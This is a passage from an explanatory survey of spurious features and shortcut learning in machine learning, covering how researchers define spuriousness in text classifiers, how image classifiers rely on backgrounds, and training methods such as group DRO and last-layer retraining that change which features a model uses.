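where X(z) is the input that would have arisen if Z had been z. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the output of a sentiment classifier, for example, so the classifier should be invariant to the cuisine.

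This definition specifies what it means for a model to ignore Z on each input, but the analyst still has to choose Z. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this choice to distinguish invariance tests, which change something the analyst believes is causally irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label.

Ordinary datasets never contain both versions of the same review, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for data that people can collect. These implications depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

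Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Let Z be whether the review is positive or negative. A third factor may influence both Z and the votes. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat and also get more votes. An invariant predictor's outputs must then be independent of Z, so it has to predict "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews, even if readers vote differently on them.

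Now suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from a review. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the text. Let Z be the film's genre. The outputs now have to be independent of genre only among films with the same rating. If 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings, and a classifier that ignores genre is right 90% of the time for both good and bad ratings, it will predict "good" for 74% of comedies and 42% of horror films. This gap could be mistaken for reliance on genre, and forcing the two figures to be equal would make the classifier worse.

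When Z is race or sex, the condition for helpfulness votes is the fairness standard demographic parity, and the condition for star ratings is equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. Equalized odds can also apply when the text causes the label, if the link between Z and the label comes from how the examples were selected. On a set of product reviews, Veitch and colleagues found that a penalty based on the wrong condition made a model more sensitive to changes in sentiment words. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can satisfy it on a whole dataset and still change its answer when someone edits a single review.

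The definition can also discard useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. X(z) reflects everything that a change of sentiment would have altered, including the amount of detail, so an invariant predictor has to ignore detail too. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariant predictors exclude such information even when it would help in every setting. They say that whether such a dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement".

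### Should a single word predict the label?

For language, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a rule that needs no judgement about particular words. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature says anything about the label on its own. With two labels, that means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where the features are usually words. Any departure from this is an artefact of the dataset. They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also follow a "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

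Their rule leads to a simple statistical test and explains why collecting more data does not help. Suppose an unbiased source contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples with the word "amazing", and the dataset's builders reject a share r of the negative ones. The positive share rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if they reject half. A larger dataset has the same bias but makes it easier to detect. If 55% of the examples with a word are positive, that share is one standard error from 50% with 100 examples and ten standard errors away with 10,000.

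Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They found far more artefacts than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to", which were associated with the label "neutral". The associations affected a trained model. Given only one word as input, the model assigned the associated label an average probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with strong statistical associations than for words with weak ones.

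The rule also flags legitimate features. Gardner and colleagues tested whether a phrase belongs with the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs with the noun, because English hardly allows anything else. They accept that this is not an artefact. They also accept that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful when the only goal is to classify reviews accurately, and object to it only when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language.

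Eisenstein replies that the rule confuses whether a word is informative about the label with whether changing the word would change the label. He invents a small grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, 80% of the sentences about pizza might be positive and 80% of those about sushi negative. "Pizza" is then informative about the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment.

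A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it.

| Word | Informative on its own? | Would changing it change the label? |
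|---|---|---|
| "Pizza", if reviewers like pizza | yes | no |
| "Wasn't", if negation is evenly balanced | no | yes |
| "Delicious", in most real reviews | yes | yes |

Eisenstein thinks researchers should concentrate on words like "pizza" in the first row. Making every word uninformative would require an exact balance for each rule of the grammar, which real language almost never has, and would also remove legitimate evidence such as "delicious". He acknowledges that his own criterion doesn't fully explain which features researchers object to. They have long objected to models that associate negation with contradiction, but seldom object to a sentiment model that relies on adjectives. "Wasn't" and "delicious" both affect the label in his grammar, so neither informativeness nor invariance can explain why researchers treat them differently.

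### "Titanic" and "not"

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities from causal inference to distinguish words like "pizza" from words like "wasn't".

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** among examples that have the word and the label, the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the word.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** among examples that have neither the word nor the label, the probability that adding the word would produce the label.

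They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. Suppose that replacing "not" would change the label of 70 out of 100 negative reviews that contain it, and that adding "not" would turn 20 out of 100 positive reviews negative. The word "not" then has a PN of 0.7, a PS of 0.2 and a spuriousness of 0.8. For the film title "Titanic", both probabilities are close to zero, because a review that praises "Titanic" would still be positive if the title were changed to "Ip Man".

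Both words are spurious by this definition, but a sentiment model should ignore "Titanic" and use "not", which even a human reader needs. Using "not" is a mistake only if the model treats it as sufficient by itself. *Spawrious* makes a similar distinction for images. People use context too, and a background becomes harmful when it triggers a prediction without the object in the picture.

The distinction affects how researchers should test models. Replacing "Titanic" and checking that the output stays the same is a fair test, but replacing "not" often changes the correct answer. To test whether a model treats a feature as sufficient, researchers have to keep the feature and change something else, which introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter, using sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first does not imply the second. RoBERTa got 93.6%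 of these pairs right when they came from the same collection as its training data, but 56.2% when they came from a challenge set with rarer grammar. The lower score may be due to trouble with the grammar as much as to reliance on shared words.

The probabilities also depend on context. The word "Titanic" matters a great deal in the review "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word and so make every feature spurious. They suggest accepting features with a high PS in practice. Even then, the definition handles weak evidence poorly. Calling a film "long" rarely settles whether a review is positive, so the word has a low PN and a low PS and is classed with "Titanic", even though it reveals something about the reviewer's opinion.

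### What someone has to supply

By May 2026 the field still had no unified definition of a shortcut, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They list three competing definitions: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. They add their own definition, which compares two features in a particular model.

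Li, Gai and Zhang measure shortcut bias with two sets of image pairs. In the colour and digit example, pairs in the first set differ in colour but not in digit class, and pairs in the second differ in digit class but not in colour. For each set, they calculate how often the model gives the two images the same answer, minus how often the two have the same true label. A model that follows colour scores −1 on the first set and +1 on the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores, which is 1 for this model and 0 for one that follows the digit.

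This measure handles the star-and-moon network correctly because it depends on what the model does when the features disagree. But it requires a true label for every input and places few limits on what can be a feature. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that any model with an accuracy between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The model's own output can usually serve as that shortcut, so the definition hardly separates reliance on an unintended feature from ordinary error.

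All of these definitions need something that the training data do not contain.

| Definition | How someone divides the input | What else someone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | Core part and remainder | The deployment distribution |
| Stability across environments | No named features needed | Which environments are possible |
| Counterfactual invariance | The property Z | The possible values of Z and the direction of causation |
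| Competency problems | Words, phrases or other "simple" features | The unbiased source that the dataset should match |
| Necessity and sufficiency | The word and its context | What may replace the word |
| Shortcut bias | The two features to compare | The true label for every input |

Some definitions assume even more. The survey by Ye and colleagues, for example, starts with attributes that are already spurious and describes how they become associated with labels. The definition based on stability across environments assumes the least about features, since nobody has to name a feature such as colour. But someone still has to decide which datasets to treat as separate environments, and that decision determines which correlations can vary. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

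That knowledge has to include what the model is for. Someone who wants a pasture detector could use the conditional independence formula with grass as the core part and choose a deployment distribution in which animals are equally common on and off pasture. The cow's outline would then be the spurious feature.

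## When a model should use background context

A distant brown shape in a meadow is more likely to be a cow than the same shape on a frozen lake, and a farmer would take the meadow into account. A cow detector that ignores grass, as the relevance argument says it should, loses this information, but one that depends on grass fails to recognize cows on a beach. Which fault is worse depends on how clearly the animal shows in the picture and how often cows will appear away from grass.

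### How context helps people

People recognise objects faster and more accurately in familiar surroundings. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, describe this as a general consensus among researchers. They recount a 1975 experiment in which Palmer showed people a scene and then asked them to categorise an object. Seeing a kitchen counter first made people more accurate at categorising a loaf of bread and less accurate at categorising a bass drum.

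Surroundings matter most when the object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. One picture in the review shows a street with the same indistinct blob twice, once turned by 90 degrees. Observers describe one blob as a car and the other as a pedestrian. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that, in low-resolution images, people who saw only an object's surroundings recognised it about as often as people who saw only the object.

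Hollingworth and Henderson argued in 1998 that people perceive an object independently of the scene, and that earlier results suggesting otherwise came from response bias. On this view, someone who is unsure what they saw on a kitchen counter says "bread" because bread is likely to be there. Oliva and Torralba cite later experiments that support an effect on perception itself, including one in which people saw each scene for only 80 milliseconds, but they leave the question open. Context helps people answer correctly on either account, but if Hollingworth and Henderson are right, people can do so by guessing what a kitchen is likely to contain, without recognizing the bread.

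### Putting objects on new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made the standard measurement of how much image classifiers use backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then cut the objects out and recombined them with backgrounds in several ways:

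- **Background only:** a strip of the surrounding scene covers the object.
- **Same class:** the object appears on the background of another image from its own class, such as a dog on another dog's lawn.
- **Random class:** the object appears on a background from a class chosen at random.
- **Next class:** the background always comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it is always misleading.

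The background gap is a model's accuracy on the same-class images minus its accuracy on the random-class images. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
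| Same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, so the researchers compared two sets of pasted images. If they had compared the random-class images with the originals, the first model's drop would have looked like 20 points instead of 6.

Five models trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, and five trained on the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the second group's gaps were larger. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

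They also looked for images that needed their background, counting those where a model classified the original correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. About 35% of the test images met this condition. That figure probably overestimates how often the right background is necessary. A random background usually belongs to another class, so it can mislead the model as well as remove useful context. The count also has no same-class comparison to allow for the damage from cutting and pasting.

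A more severe test searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model output the background's class. The most effective insect background made the model label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These results show how often an adversary who could choose any background could mislead the model, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary photograph would cause the same mistake.

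Training on images with backgrounds from random classes prevented the model from using the background to predict an object's class. This model was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original images when tested on images with random-class backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on images with next-class backgrounds. Given only backgrounds, it was 15% accurate, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background would have helped.

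### Do better models rely less on backgrounds?

The measurements in *Noise or Signal* support its introduction, which reports that more accurate models exploit backgrounds more and are also more robust to changes in them. The abstract instead reports that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. Among the five models trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate scored 67.9% on the ordinary ImageNet test and the most accurate scored 80.0%. The most accurate model classified 20.6% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 15.7% for the least accurate, but its background gap was 7.8 points instead of 13.6. The models in between did not follow the pattern exactly, but the trend across a larger set of models was the same.

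Extracting information from a background and keeping it from overriding the object are different abilities, so a model can improve at both. The better models were more able to guess an animal from an empty scene and less likely to stick to that guess when the scene contained a different animal.

### How far the scene is from the object

ImageNet-9 includes matching and mismatched backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k to study the cases in between, and describe it in *How Far Is Too Far?* They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They measured how far each new object's class was from the original's by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers assign to each class. Two kinds of bird are close by this measure, while a bird and a television are far apart.

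For all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance between classes grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. The drop remained after controlling for the size and position of the pasted object. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs. When the object was removed from the scene, six representative models still chose its label from ImageNet's 1,000 in 13.3% of cases.

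For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance, so the models recognised unrelated objects better than related ones. This happened more often with scenes of human activity, while natural scenes accounted for most of the interference. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

The researchers also examined the internals of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. In some of its errors, many patches supported the correct object. The correct class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule for choosing between the top two classes corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on the images used to choose the rule. In these cases, the model had information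 about the object but combined it badly with information from the rest of the image. However, most of the fall in accuracy came from images in which few patches supported the correct object.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, studied object detectors, which must locate each object as well as name it. They scored each pairing of object and scene by how often the two occur together compared with chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in an indoor pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden. When they replaced the backgrounds of single-object photographs, five detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors usually proposed no box around a missed object, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the losses.

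The detectors did best when the object and scene had a middling compatibility score. The pattern was weaker but still present in unedited photographs. Average precision (a standard score for detectors) was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth of 36,335 pairings than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues think that the detectors learn narrow ranges of lighting, size and arrangement for familiar scenes, and fail when an object only partly fits them. Familiar scenes may also differ in other ways, such as being more cluttered.

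The steady decline in one study and the peak in the other may both be correct, because the researchers measured different things. Bersch and colleagues found that distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of classes produced curves shaped differently from their own. Researchers therefore need to define "unusual background" before they can say how much harm it does.

A model can also be less accurate in an unusual setting for reasons unrelated to the setting. The CounterAnimal dataset divides animal photographs into those with common backgrounds and those with rare backgrounds, on which the image-and-caption model CLIP does worse. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced CLIP's errors to regions of each picture and attributed only about 7% of those on CounterAnimal to the background, with similar shares for common and rare backgrounds. In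 most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method assigns each error by the overlap between a heat map and the object, so it may miss cases where the background led CLIP to choose the wrong one of two similar animals. When the same researchers edited backgrounds directly, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with drops of over 50 points for some of the 33 classes and close to zero for others.

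### When the background should decide

A simple calculation shows why no single rule about using backgrounds can be right. Suppose a model has to tell cows from seals in a set of photographs, half showing cows and half showing seals. The photographs are blurred, so the animal's shape alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. In training, the background matches the animal 95% of the time, with cows on grass and seals on beaches. The two cues are independent given the class, so a cow's shape is as easy to make out on a beach as on grass.

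| Shape suggests | Background | Share of training images | Shape alone | Best combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right animal | matches | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | right | right |
| the wrong animal | matches | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% | wrong | right |
| the right animal | does not match | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | right | wrong |
| the wrong animal | does not match | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% | wrong | wrong |

The cues disagree in the second and third rows, which make up 23% of the images, and the background is right in most of these (19% of all images). The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore follows the background when the cues disagree. When they agree, both cues give the same answer, so the best rule can follow the background every time and ignore the animal. This rule is right on 95% of images overall, but it is always wrong when the background does not match. A model that uses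 only shape is right 80% of the time whether or not the background matches, so it has better worst-group accuracy.

Outside the training data, the background rule is right exactly as often as animals appear in their usual setting. The shape rule is right 80% of the time, so the background rule is more accurate only where more than 80% of the animals are in their usual setting. It is 10 points more accurate than the shape rule at a site where 90% are, and 20 points less accurate at a site where 60% are.

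The answer changes if the animals are easier to see. Under the independence assumption, and with equally common classes, the evidence from two cues combines by adding their log-odds:

- shape that is right 80% of the time: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- background that is right 95% of the time: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- shape that is right 99% of the time: ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60

When the shape and background cues conflict, the model follows the more reliable one. If the shape cue is 99% reliable and the background is less reliable, the model always follows shape and is right 99% of the time, wherever the animal stands. The background should still affect the model's confidence, because the shape cue is 99.9% likely to be right when the background agrees with it and 84% likely when it does not.

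Real collections contain both clear and blurred pictures. If the split is even, the best rule for the training distribution uses shape for the clear pictures and background for the blurred ones. This rule is right 97% of the time, compared with 95% for background alone and 89.5% for shape alone. On mismatched images its accuracy is 49.5%, because it correctly classifies nearly all the clear animals and none of the blurred ones. A cow detector that follows this rule correctly classifies a clear picture of a cow on a beach, and relies on grass only when the animal is blurred.

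The independence assumption is often wrong. For example, an animal may be camouflaged in its usual habitat and stand out elsewhere, which makes its shape least reliable where the background is most helpful. The numbers would then change, but the designer would still need to know how reliable each cue is and how often the cues will agree in use.

### Learning what a background means at a new site

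A designer often does not know in advance how frequently the background will match the label at a new site. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can sometimes learn this from unlabelled data collected there. The method uses a feature whose link to the label is stable across sites, such as shape, to work out what an unstable feature, such as grass, currently indicates.

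In the example, the shape predictor first labels all the photographs from the new site. About a fifth of these labels are wrong. The method then looks at the photographs with grass, finds the share q that the shape predictor labelled "cow", and corrects it for the predictor's errors:

P(cow | grass) = (q + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Here ε₁ is the predictor's accuracy on cows and ε₀ its accuracy on seals, both 0.8. If the predictor labels 74% of the grassy photographs "cow", the true share of cows is (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%. If it labels 26% of them "cow", the true share is 10%, and grass at this site is evidence for a seal. The last step combines the new estimate with the shape cue by adding their log-odds, and adjusts the sum if one class is more common.

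With this method, a predictor that uses the unstable feature can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because the errors in those labels are unrelated to the background and average out. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabelled data, the method finds the best possible combination of the two features. The proof assumes that the stable feature really is stable and predicts the label better than chance, and that the two features are independent given the label.

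The method was tested on artificial data in which the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched the label 95% and 70% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. An ordinary network scored 9.9%, a network restricted to the stable feature scored 74.9%, and the method scored 89.2% out of a possible 90%. It did almost as well, at 88.6%, on data that broke the independence assumption.

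The gains on real images were smaller. When Eastwood and colleagues trained on other styles of picture and tested on sketches, accuracy rose from 65.4% with an ordinary network to 71.8% with their method, but 4.3 points of that gain came before the model adapted to the sketches. On a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well. The researchers think the greatest practical obstacle is the need for a stable and well-calibrated predictor. The method also needs a collection of similar pictures to adapt to, which someone identifying a single holiday photograph doesn't have.

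### When context replaces the object

Another test is whether the context adds to the evidence from the object or replaces it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines a background as harmful if it triggers a class without the object, and applies this criterion to ImageNet. *Spawrious* adopts the same criterion.

Neuhaus and colleagues' main example is the hummingbird feeder. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds clearly show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. That was enough for four classifiers to label pictures of feeders with no bird as "hummingbird". They also gave that label to pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" was an available answer. The researchers inspected candidate features for each class and found 322 features like the feeder in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

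Labeling bees at a feeder "hummingbird" is better evidence of a fault than giving an empty feeder that label, because a correct label was available for the bees and the feeder outweighed the evidence for it. When a classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels and none describes an empty feeder, "hummingbird" may be the most sensible guess, although high confidence in that guess is harder to defend.

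The example of the blurred cows and seals shows that the most accurate rule for the training data can fail this test. That rule labels every grassy scene "cow", whatever animal is in it. With clear pictures, the best rule bases the label on the animal and uses grass only as supporting evidence.

The criterion does not catch the opposite fault, though. A model that requires both a cow's outline and grass passes, because it does not label an empty pasture as a cow, but it misses every cow on a beach. Testing for both faults requires images of the context without the object and images of the object without its usual context. ImageNet-9's background-only and random-class images, for example, provide both.

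### Separate predictions for the object and the scene

Most methods for dealing with backgrounds try to suppress them. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues that this discards useful evidence, for example when a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden. Its method makes one prediction from the whole image and another from a crop around the object. A class-agnostic detector proposes the crops and scores how much each looks like a complete object. The method weights each prediction's confidence by a score of this kind and keeps the prediction with the higher weighted confidence.

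The table compares the two predictions with the combined one. For the last two rows, the researchers also trained the object classifier on crops.

| Test images | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Household objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
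| Dog breeds with switched backgrounds (*Spawrious*) | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

On the ordinary photographs, the combination was slightly better than either prediction alone. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the general benefit of averaging two models rather than to context.

The method's weakness shows on the dog breeds, where the combined answer was 45 points better than the whole-picture prediction but 11 points worse than the crop. Choosing the more confident answer works only if a model is less confident when the background is misleading. If a model has learned that a background nearly always goes with one breed, it will be confident about that breed on that background, even in a test where the pairing has changed.

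Fungi were the one case in the table where removing the background clearly reduced accuracy. Many species grow only under certain conditions, and the background of a photograph may show those conditions or other specimens nearby. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for the classifier trained on crops and from 18.6% to 13.6% for BioCLIP, a model designed to recognise species. The detector also drew poorer boxes around fungi, so some of the loss may come from bad crops.

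For animals, whether including the habitat helped depended on the model. The table's classifier did better without the surroundings, even on common backgrounds. When SigLIP2, a larger model trained on images and text, was given only the crop, it lost 1.0 point on common backgrounds and gained 0.6 on rare ones. For SigLIP2, combining the two predictions did better than either alone, reaching 92.6% on common backgrounds and 84.3% on rare ones.

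### What is there and what is likely

A model that identifies mushrooms can reasonably use habitat as evidence when someone wants the most probable name for a mushroom they have found. The same model would be a poor choice for an ecologist who wants to know whether a species has spread to new places. It will tend to miss the species in places where it was not previously known, so the survey will reproduce the range already on record.

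Whether a model should use background context depends on whether its task is to identify what is in the picture or what is likely to be there. The dispute over response bias in people involves a similar distinction, since a person who sees a kitchen and guesses "bread" may be right without having seen any. Guessing from the background is fine for sorting holiday photographs, but it is less useful for a camera meant to detect cows on a motorway, because the camera has to report a cow even though the background makes one improbable.

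A model should use background context when its task is partly about the surroundings. Oliva and Torralba observe that a parking meter on the roof of a house is certainly not the one a driver is looking for. A driver's assistant should use the roof as evidence, while a program that counts parking meters should ignore it. Janouskova and colleagues show a dog that is hard to identify without its owners beside it. The owners are among the best clues for a model that has to determine whose dog it is, but they are only context for a model that names breeds.

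## Ways of telling a learner which features to use

Models are normally trained only on inputs and labels, so designers who have decided which features a model should use need another way to impose that decision. They can sort the examples into groups, mark part of each image, delete features from a trained model, or choose among several models that fit the same data.

### Labelling groups of examples

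Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs a second label on every training example. Someone who suspects that a bird classifier relies on backgrounds records whether each background is land or water. With the two kinds of bird, this makes four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

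minimise over models θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ in g)

Ordinary training can therefore favour a model that does very well on the usual backgrounds and badly on the rest, whereas group DRO favours one that does moderately well on both.

Changing the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which leaves little loss to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept their networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with and without early stopping. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the groups indicate whether a pair contains a negation word.

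| Dataset | Ordinary, default settings | Group DRO, default settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

An ordinary network that cannot fit all its training data tends to fit the smallest group worst, because errors on that group barely affect the average. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by less than three percentage points on each dataset.

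The objective makes errors in a rare group matter as much as errors in a common one, but the network can still use the background wherever that does not hurt performance on the worst group. This suits a designer who wants the model to work for every pairing of bird and scene. However, the groups are based only on features that someone recorded. For example, grouping sentence pairs by negation does not discourage reliance on shared words, which Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed in BERT on the same kind of task.

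Recording every feature is not practical either. Five yes-or-no features and two labels make 64 groups, and many of them would have few or no examples. If the unintended feature matches the label perfectly in training, the groups that would show whether the model relies on it are empty.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on unusual backgrounds may not have learned to recognise birds, or it may have learned the birds' features but given them too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated which was true by training ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with more or fewer mismatched backgrounds. They then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

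| Training images with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched pairs could classify the birds once the misleading scenery was removed. Some of that ability may have come from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets where the networks did not have this advantage.

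Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the earlier layers of a trained classifier, which extract features, and replaces the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those features. It trains the new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. A penalty encourages this layer to give most features no weight. The designer needs group labels only for the held-out examples, and retraining takes minutes even for a model trained on all of ImageNet.

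The next table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. Just Train Twice estimates which training examples are the exceptions, and Spread Spurious Attribute extends group labels from a small set of examples to the rest of the training data. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which the unintended features are mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
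|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect when the background usually matches the bird.

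Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network has already extracted. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network held too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to recover it well. Reliance on texture was also hard to correct. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings raised the share of its answers based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on such pictures from scratch. The retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

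The paper describes a 2023 follow-up that doesn't need the balanced set. It randomly holds out some training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss. This saves labelling, but it assumes that the high-loss examples are the ones where the unintended feature leads to wrong predictions. Just Train Twice makes a similar assumption, which failed when the network learned both features at the same time.

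### Marking the object in the image

A person can mark the part of an image that the model should use, instead of saying which group the image belongs to. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) collected such marks for more than a million images across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The researchers made the marks from heat maps of a trained network's features instead of drawing them by hand. For each class, they took the five features that best predicted it in the network. Five paid online workers judged each feature after seeing a description of the class, with three example images, and a display of the feature. The display had the five images that activated the feature most strongly, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it. The workers chose whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object,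 a separate object or the background. If at least three chose "main object", the feature counted as core, and if at least three chose one of the other answers, it counted as spurious. The heat maps of a class's core features became the marks on its images.

This produced 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs of class and feature. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. A second group of workers checked whether each feature's heat maps highlighted the same thing across many images, and found that they did for 96% of the core features and 87% of the spurious ones.

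The workers judged what belongs to an object, and their answers serve as the dataset's labels for what a classifier should use. The two often match, but Singla and colleagues point out that a flame can be so bright that it hides the matchstick, and then the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there. A feature's status also depends on the class. One feature that seems to detect mountains is spurious for marmots, skis and Alpine ibexes, but core for volcanoes and valleys.

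Their training method, core risk minimisation, adds random noise outside the marked area and trains the network to classify the result:

x* = x + z × (1 − c)

Here x is the image, z is the noise, and c is the mask. The mask is 1 for core pixels and 0 for the rest, with values in between where the boundary is uncertain. A designer who wants the model to use some context can weaken the noise or enlarge the mask. For an image without a mask, c is 1 everywhere and training proceeds as usual.

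The networks overfitted to the noise, so the researchers added it to only about half of the batches. They also penalised the network when small changes outside the mask affected its loss. With both measures, accuracy on images with noise outside the core area rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy with noise on the core area fell, as intended, from 12.1% to 9.0%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed (74.4% to 75.0%).

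The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so a network could improve its score by learning to tolerate noise around an object, yet still be misled by a real photograph of the wrong background. Training on random backgrounds addresses that problem more directly. Neither method affects unintended features inside the object's outline, such as the object's texture or a ruler lying across a skin lesion.

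### Removing features from inside a model

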